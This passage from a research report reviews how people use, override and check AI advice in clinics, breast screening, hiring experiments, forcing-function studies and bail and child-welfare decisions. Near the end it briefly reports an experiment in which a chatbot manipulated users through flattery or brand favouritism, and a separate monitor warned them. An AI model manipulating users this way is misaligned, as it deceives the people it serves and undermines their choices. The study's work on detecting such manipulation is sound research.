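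Much of the work was deciding what should trigger a red warning. In early tests, the pop-ups appeared whenever the patient's history was missing details, even ones that Penda's clinicians did not normally record, so Penda made the rule more lenient. In another early fault, acknowledging one red warning made the model check the clinician's unfinished notes, which could trigger another red warning.

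For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The analysis covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Kind of error | First month | Next seven weeks, with active encouragement |
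|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the first month, clinicians had training but little further encouragement, and the tool had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. Penda could see why because the software also ran, with its warnings hidden, for clinicians without access. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings hardly acted on them. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach others, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among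 the rest.

Easy access alone was therefore not enough. But encouragement may not explain the whole improvement, because Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the warnings during the first month. Early in that month, red warnings were also not reliably visible. In one visit during that time, the software produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of an infant's breathing. The infant died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

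In the later period, there was about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These are large effects for a tool that only comments on notes. However, the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, especially when raters judge how well the clinician took a history. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

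The median visit lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). Visits in which the tool ran few checks took about as long in both groups, and the gap grew with the number of checks. This suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to the tool's comments, which they received without having to ask.

Clinicians may also have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the software rated at least one part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. The tool seems to have built skill over these few weeks, although critics worry that such tools erode it over longer periods.

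### Whether patients got better

Fewer errors in the notes should mean healthier patients, but this has been hard to show. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of the patients Penda reached by phone after a visit with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% after a visit without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms.

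Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted effects differ in direction, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool helped patients, though it makes a very large benefit or a large harm unlikely.

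The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people. Six Kenyan family physicians did judge the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient. WEMU also describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow warning prompted her to check his heart, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The case shows how an optional warning can work when someone chooses to open it, though not how often this happens.

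### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

PRAIM was an observational study that did not randomly assign scans to be read with or without AI, and the radiologists who switched viewers left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. After this correction, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall rate was no higher with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3 without it.

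More than half of the extra cancers were very early ones, confined to the milk ducts. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with the AI and 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers the figures were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the early cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more of them is a mixed benefit. Longer follow-up should show how many later cancers the AI prevents.

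The study's "safety net" alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations. Radiologists accepted 48% of these alerts, compared with a typical rate of about 13% for drug interaction warnings. Yet the alerts were not much more likely to be useful. About 9% led to a cancer diagnosis, while about 8% of alerts at the hospital with 48 alerts per admission were clinically significant. The two percentages measure different things, and some of the rejected alerts may have been right. Still, the comparison suggests that people will tolerate a high proportion of false alarms if alarms are rare and missing a real one could be very serious.

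In the randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

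The trial's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it passed that test. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" matches the counts (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

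The evidence that screening improved is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for the earliest ones, so this result is less open than the German one to the objection that radiologists were finding harmless disease. Radiologists also did much less reading. The trial tested the scoring and the marks on the images together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

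### Advice aimed at likely mistakes

A designer can give selective advice, which targets the decisions a person is likely to get wrong, instead of giving everyone the best overall answer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this approach in the hiring experiment that Forbes India described, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They randomly assigned 1,083 online participants to one of four algorithms or to no advice.

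Participants knew each invented applicant's job role, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants therefore needed no help with engineers but a lot with the other applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

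| Algorithm | Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No advice | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Best answer for all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| Triage | As Predictive, but silent on two types where knowing the role helps more | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | Best answer for non-engineers, but silent on the same two types | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Best answer for non-engineers, never silent | 81.6% |

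At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the Predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. But most type E applicants who were not engineers were bad, so the Complementary algorithm recommended rejecting the whole type. This left people to hire the engineers against its advice, which they mostly did. Participants departed from the Complementary algorithm's advice 25.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the Predictive one, but they made better decisions with the Complementary algorithm. Judging the two algorithms by how often people followed them would therefore have favored the worse one.

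The algorithm that performed best gave advice on every applicant, so the experiment supports aiming advice at likely mistakes more clearly than it supports withholding advice. The difference between that algorithm and Complementary Triage, which withheld advice on some applicants, was not statistically significant. In theory Complementary Triage should have done better, because a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake with it. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its more complicated scheme was harder to use. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked, and the results were stronger among those who got them all right.

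The researchers had invented the applicants, so they knew exactly what information each side had, which a real employer would not. For real settings, they propose an algorithm based on people's past mistakes. It finds the kinds of cases in which unaided people usually chose wrongly, recommends the opposite choice in those cases, and otherwise gives no advice. This requires knowing how the rejected options would have turned out, but a company rarely learns whether the applicants it turned away would have been good employees. It also requires a guess about how people will respond to the advice. With the same data on unaided decisions, the method produced different algorithms depending on how strongly the researchers assumed that people follow advice when their own judgment is wrong and ignore it when their judgment is right.

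### How often the systems interrupt

The deployed systems reduce effort on most cases and add attention to the rest, but the share of cases that get extra attention varies widely. The German alert appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, and the Swedish trial kept a second radiologist only for scans with the highest score. With AI Consult, more than a third of visits produced at least one red pop-up warning, although OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes the tool as a safety net that "activates only when there might be an error".

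AI Consult reduced errors anyway, so interruptions don't have to be rare to be useful. But Penda had to coach its staff to act on them, and some clinicians still complained about the number of alerts. None of these studies varied only the number of interruptions. The drug alerts suggest that fewer, better-chosen interruptions may work better, but nobody has measured the best number.

### Silence as approval

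If a system warns people only when it detects a problem, they may assume that no warning means all is well. Penda's first design for the new version showed nothing when the model found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick so that they could move on. The tick removed the delay, but it also looks more like approval than a blank screen does.

A green rating is weak evidence that the care was right. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits whose last rating was green, and treatment errors in 33.6%. For red ratings the figures were 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colour does help predict errors in diagnosis and treatment. It barely helps predict errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. These figures combine clinicians who saw the ratings with clinicians who did not, so they can't show whether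 seeing a green rating made anyone less careful.

In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one, which is clearer evidence that an aid's silence can mislead people. The German software's "normal" tag signals approval more explicitly than silence does, and Eisemann and colleagues themselves suggest it may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls.

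Their data allow a rough check on whether the tag also led radiologists to miss cancers, because the software rated the comparison group's scans without showing the ratings. Scans rated normal went to a consensus conference 5.2% of the time in the AI group and 5.1% in the comparison group. But radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans rated normal in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. One would expect this difference if the tag sometimes reassured radiologists wrongly, but also if some of them moved scans that worried them to their usual viewer. The figures are based on only 45 cancers.

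Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it would have led to about 16 missed cancers, while the safety net's accepted alerts resulted in 204 diagnoses. The tag did little harm here because few of the scans rated normal contained cancer. At Penda, where a third of the visits with a green rating for treatment contained a treatment error, a clinician who took the tick as approval would miss much more. Penda could test for this by comparing visits in which clinicians saw a green tick with visits in which the software hid the green tick it would have shown.

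## Friction added on purpose

In some experiments, people who had to do a little extra work before accepting an AI's advice caught more of its mistakes. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that effort is only an obstacle. But the extra work can also make people use less of the AI's good advice, and in other experiments it didn't help.

### Ways to interrupt a decision

Researchers call these added steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt clinicians who may have settled on an answer too quickly.

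One form of deliberate friction is the human-first workflow, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice and can then change it. Both answers are on the screen, so a disagreement is hard to miss. The German mammography software works this way on suspicious scans.

A delay is less strict. The system hides its advice for a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, to give people time to form their own view, but it doesn't require them to form one. Advice on request is milder still, because people can see the advice whenever they click a button. Someone who always clicks straight away gets no more time to think than if the advice had been shown from the start.

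The system can also ask the user a question about its advice. For example, an AI that proposes a plan for writing a report might ask what assumption one of the steps relies on. The user has to read the step to answer.

Federico Cabitza, Chiara Natali and colleagues have developed an approach they call frictional AI, in which the system can present arguments for two opposing answers instead of recommending one. A doctor might read arguments for and against a fracture, then decide which are stronger. The doctor can't passively accept the system's answer, because it doesn't give a single one. But well-written arguments don't necessarily help someone who can't judge them. Xu and colleagues found that showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers didn't help them catch its errors.

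### The experiment with meals

In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test of forcing functions, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them. On a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

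Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it, and some had no AI. Each person tried two of these arrangements. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
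| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. They made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to choose the strictest.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. When people rated how much they wanted to use the system often, the forcing designs averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale and the ordinary ones 3.8, which is not a significant difference. People did find the forcing designs more complex. The evidence for the trade-off is a correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. This correlation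 could arise even if the design had no effect on liking, because someone who notices the AI's repeated mistakes, such as missing the rice, will probably like it less.

### What the extra caution cost

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also did worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues do not list accuracy for those meals separately, but based on their other figures it must have been about 72% when the advice appeared immediately (0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8 = 56) and about 67% with the forcing designs (0.75 × 67 + 0.25 × 27 = 57). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the experiment as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

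The forcing designs therefore gained about 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. If p is the AI's accuracy, the net effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × 19 − p × 5

Forcing designs raise accuracy only if p, the share of the AI's suggestions that are right, is below 19/24, or about 79%. The AI in the experiment was just under that limit. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, the designs would lower their accuracy by almost 4 points. They would still be worth using if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These figures come from rounded averages, so the exact limit is uncertain, and it would differ for other tasks. For the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 56%.

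A forced pause gives people a reason to think but no new information about when the AI fails. Pay and feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, where people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, both halves got better at spotting the ingredient to remove. But on the full task, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2% to 11%, while the rest went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. So the people who already did better at the task gained more. They also rated the forcing designs as less trustworthy and less appealing than the ordinary ones. The other half showed no such dislike, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit them.

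### Making it cheaper to check

Forcing functions make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Designers can also make it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what it is likely to gain them. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, perhaps because checking them doesn't always save time. For example, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take as long as reading the passage.

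The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually set to be right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Tracing a highlighted line through such a maze is far easier than searching for the exit.

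The second study gave the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighting, but people had to match it to the maze step by step, and it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. In the third study, the AI's line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it.

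In the fourth study, people followed wrong advice less often when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, perfect checking is worth 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so skipping the check can be reasonable at the lower rate. In the last study, people attached more monetary value to explanations for harder mazes and to explanations that were easier to read.

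Mazes suit this approach unusually well because a line through a wall is obviously wrong. Radiologists have no such test for a shadow on an X-ray, and highlighting it shows them where the AI looked but not whether it was right. The result is most useful for advice that people can verify in pieces, such as a quotation they can compare with its source or a sum they can redo.

Some designers have tried to combine the two approaches by giving only part of an explanation, so that people must work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance when 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. But Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that partial explanations worked less well than complete ones. If so, working out the rest took people extra effort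 without a matching benefit.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Much AI advice today is longer than a suggested ingredient or exit. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The 214 participants reviewed five such pairs, including a summary of product reviews and a set of reorganised council minutes. Three of the plans were flawed, with a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, answered any added question, judged the work again and wrote feedback.

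One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

In the raw results, people who answered the question about assumptions overlooked the fewest flaws, and those who answered the what-if question overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that had a plain button and no question, so it is unclear whether the assumptions question worked better than the button alone. Asking both questions did not significantly reduce overreliance either. Underreliance, which here meant rejecting a sound plan or draft, did not differ significantly between the groups.

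In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. But this analysis also reversed the order of all four groups from the raw results, and showed people doing better on the flawed plans instead of worse. Most likely, the researchers accidentally coded accurate answers as inaccurate in this analysis, in which case it would be evidence that the assumptions question helps.

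Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users could easily pick the wrong one. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, though the combination was also more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. Their ratings of the two single questions did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question and the plain button, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One person said the assumptions question made the review "more structured", while another found that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

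### Where added friction failed

Forcing functions have also failed where an error could be serious. In 2026, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three of them with 373 participants, who used a biased AI to help them make decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the three reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, and that the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

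One possible reason is that thinking longer doesn't help someone who has nothing to check the advice against. A person guessing whether a stranger will become violent can't spot an obvious mistake in the advice, as they could if the AI drew a route through a wall. When they reconsider, they may also rely on the same stereotypes reflected in the AI's advice.

Changing the advice itself may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were supposed to call the police only if he might turn violent. When a biased AI described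 the risk without recommending what to do, participants' decisions remained unbiased. This approach adds no waiting or extra questions, but the person still has to decide what to do about the risk.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether added friction could protect people from a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and research a work presentation. In one group, a separate program monitored the chatbot and warned people when it detected manipulation. They followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group with no monitor. Another group also had to write a response to each warning, and followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. The warnings helped, but there is no evidence that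 requiring a written response helped further.

Some researchers have found that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, as *Who Does What?* notes in a review of the roles people give to language models.

People may also tire of added friction. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, watched six designers use an AI to generate ideas for student products. The tool first worked normally. It then hid every second word of its ideas, displayed the words slowly one by one, and finally expressed the ideas as cryptic metaphors. Some designers made good use of this. One came up with their own ideas during the delay and then compared them with the AI's, which is the purpose of such a delay. Another gave up at the metaphors, saying they would "tap out". Everyone saw the metaphors last, so the study can't show whether this designer gave up because of the metaphors or the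 accumulated effort.

The designer who relied most on the AI, copying its ideas word for word, rejected every kind of friction. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it. Six people are too few to establish this, and it fits poorly with the meal experiment, where the people who gained most from forcing functions disliked them. In both studies, though, the same step could burden one person and help another.

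Whether people tolerate added effort probably also depends on whether they can stop using the system. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate it more than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort. Employers that require staff to use a system still can't make them think during a 30-second wait.

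### Friction that is withdrawn

These drawbacks are a reason to add friction only where it is likely to change a decision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest having a model choose a small share of cases for forcing functions, based on how uncertain the AI is and who is using it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as a reason to vary support between people. A simpler approach is to start with a lot of friction and remove it as evidence about the AI builds up.

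Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). An AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions, from a short list of topical treatments, to patients who have not visited a doctor. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond that, they check a weekly sample.

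The early approvals can prevent mistakes, but the later reviews can only find them after the AI has issued the prescription. A late discovery is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a drug that could do serious harm within a day. The schedule adds the most friction at the start, when people know least about the AI. If the AI proves very accurate, physicians who kept reviewing every case before approval would correct few mistakes and might reject some good prescriptions.

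However, a hundred cases are not many. An AI that made a mistake with 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a mistake would rule out error rates above about 0.6%. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear in either group.

These calculations also assume that physicians notice every mistake. A physician who sees the AI's prescription before deciding may approve a wrong one, which would make the AI's record look better than it is. For the first 100 patients, physicians could write down their own choice before seeing the AI's. That would take more of their time, but it would show how often the two disagreed, and someone else could judge which was right.

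A good record may also stop predicting the AI's performance if the company changes the AI or the patients change. A weekly sample might be slow to reveal this. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would have about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes in the first week. Having physicians approve every prescription again after each major update would reduce that risk.

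## How people override, correct and approve AI output

The argument for seamless teaming assumes, as its fifth premise, that friction can be removed. Outside the laboratory, people who work with AI still often disagree with it, sometimes after years of practice, and showing them its advice removes only a small part of the disagreement. Practice seems to change how they object more than whether they do. It is harder to tell whether their objections improve decisions, because when people override advice, researchers often can't see what following it would have led to.

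### Judges who override a bail score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a court in a large mid-Atlantic city where about 60 judges receive these scores. The algorithm recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest, and judges may override it for any reason. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

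The judges paid attention to the algorithm. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But judges can respond to advice in general and still reject it in the wrong cases.

Checking those choices is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Suppose a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) got into trouble. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, and 9 of those 70 got into trouble. The judge detained the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done. If all ten had behaved, the algorithm's failure rate would be 9 in 80, or 11%. If none had, it would be 19 in 80, or 24%. We therefore can't tell from the court's records whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm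 would have.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is severe in practice. When Angelova and her co-authors used only the best and worst cases for the missing outcomes, they could conclude just that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

The researchers estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using the court's shift system, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar people, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges shows roughly how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers extended this pattern to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains more people will see less trouble without being any better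 at predicting it.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These figures depend on the extrapolation, but several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

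The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, so a court that looked only at override rates could not tell the two groups apart. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

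Making the algorithm's recommendations binding would therefore have reduced misconduct in this city, but it would also have stopped the city's best judges from overriding them. A court that could identify those judges would do better to let them keep overriding.

### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

The Public Safety Assessment is a widely used bail score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. In two trials, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. In both trials, the main choice was between release without payment and cash bail, which requires a defendant to deposit money before going free.

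The table shows the share of all cases in which the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

| Trial | Judge more lenient | Judge stricter | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, judge did not see the score | 20.7% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Dane County, judge saw the score | 17.1% | 7.4% | 24.5% |
| Utah, judge did not see the score | 5.0% | 52.7% | 57.7% |
| Utah, judge saw the score | 5.6% | 46.1% | 51.7% |

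An override rate alone does not show how much advice influences people, because they would often have agreed with it anyway. In trials that measured this influence directly, seeing the score reduced people's disagreement with it by less than a fifth in Dane County and about a tenth in Utah.

The direction of the disagreement also differed between jurisdictions. The recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Each jurisdiction has its own rule for turning the scores into a recommendation, so a designer who wanted to remove this friction would first have to decide whether the judges or the local rule should change.

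In Dane County, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes. A mistake here meant imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble or releasing someone who would not. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that it made judges better at choosing when to override. But following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. (The analysis used interim data, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.)

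This result and the finding that an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city can both be true, because an algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. The two studies took place in different courts and measured different things. Angelova and her co-authors held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were.

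Even complete data on rearrests would not settle whether an override was right. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types. Some would stay out of trouble whether or not they had to pay bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would keep the third type from committing a crime and lead the fourth to commit one, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. A score for the risk of rearrest after release cannot identify which defendants bail would stop.

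In the Utah trial, judges who saw the score imposed cash bail less often, so the more harm someone thinks unnecessary bail does, the better they will rate those judges' decisions.

### When judges want something else

Some overrides have little to do with doubt about a prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders to divert from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of those recommended for diversion based on their scores. The score still influenced judges, as defendants who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

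One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score tends to rate as high-risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. With the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes from simulations that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

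A more accurate risk score would not settle this disagreement, because judges can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong punishment. A court system could overrule them, but that would change sentencing policy, and the court system should defend it as a policy change.

Judges also respond to the risk of blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, whereas few people notice an unnecessary detention. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from that blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. It found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, separately from the effect of the risk predictions themselves.

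*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Friction fell for a few weeks because disagreeing with the advice had become riskier for the judges, which is a poor reason to prefer the smoother decisions.

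### Screening reports of child neglect

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years, and gives the family a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the software selects an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override it.

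Supervisors have often used this power. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff accepted 61% of the automatic selections between December 2016 and November 2018 and rejected 39%. Other early research put the override rate at about a quarter.

A software fault provided unusually good evidence on whether staff could tell good scores from bad. During the tool's first year, the fault caused some screeners to see the wrong score. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that the screeners' decisions matched them more closely than they matched the scores shown, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). This test avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't depend on knowing what later happened to the children.

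The screeners could do this because they read the allegation and could look up much of the family's history. A score that was far too low might have looked odd beside a long record. It was enough for them to give the score less weight than everything else they knew, even if they didn't realise that the software was faulty. A seamless system that showed them only the score would have removed that protection.

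The tool also seems to have improved decisions when it worked properly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports from before and after its introduction. They judged which reports had deserved an investigation by whether the child was later removed from home. By that measure, screeners with the tool missed fewer serious cases and ordered fewer unnecessary investigations, for both Black and white children. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

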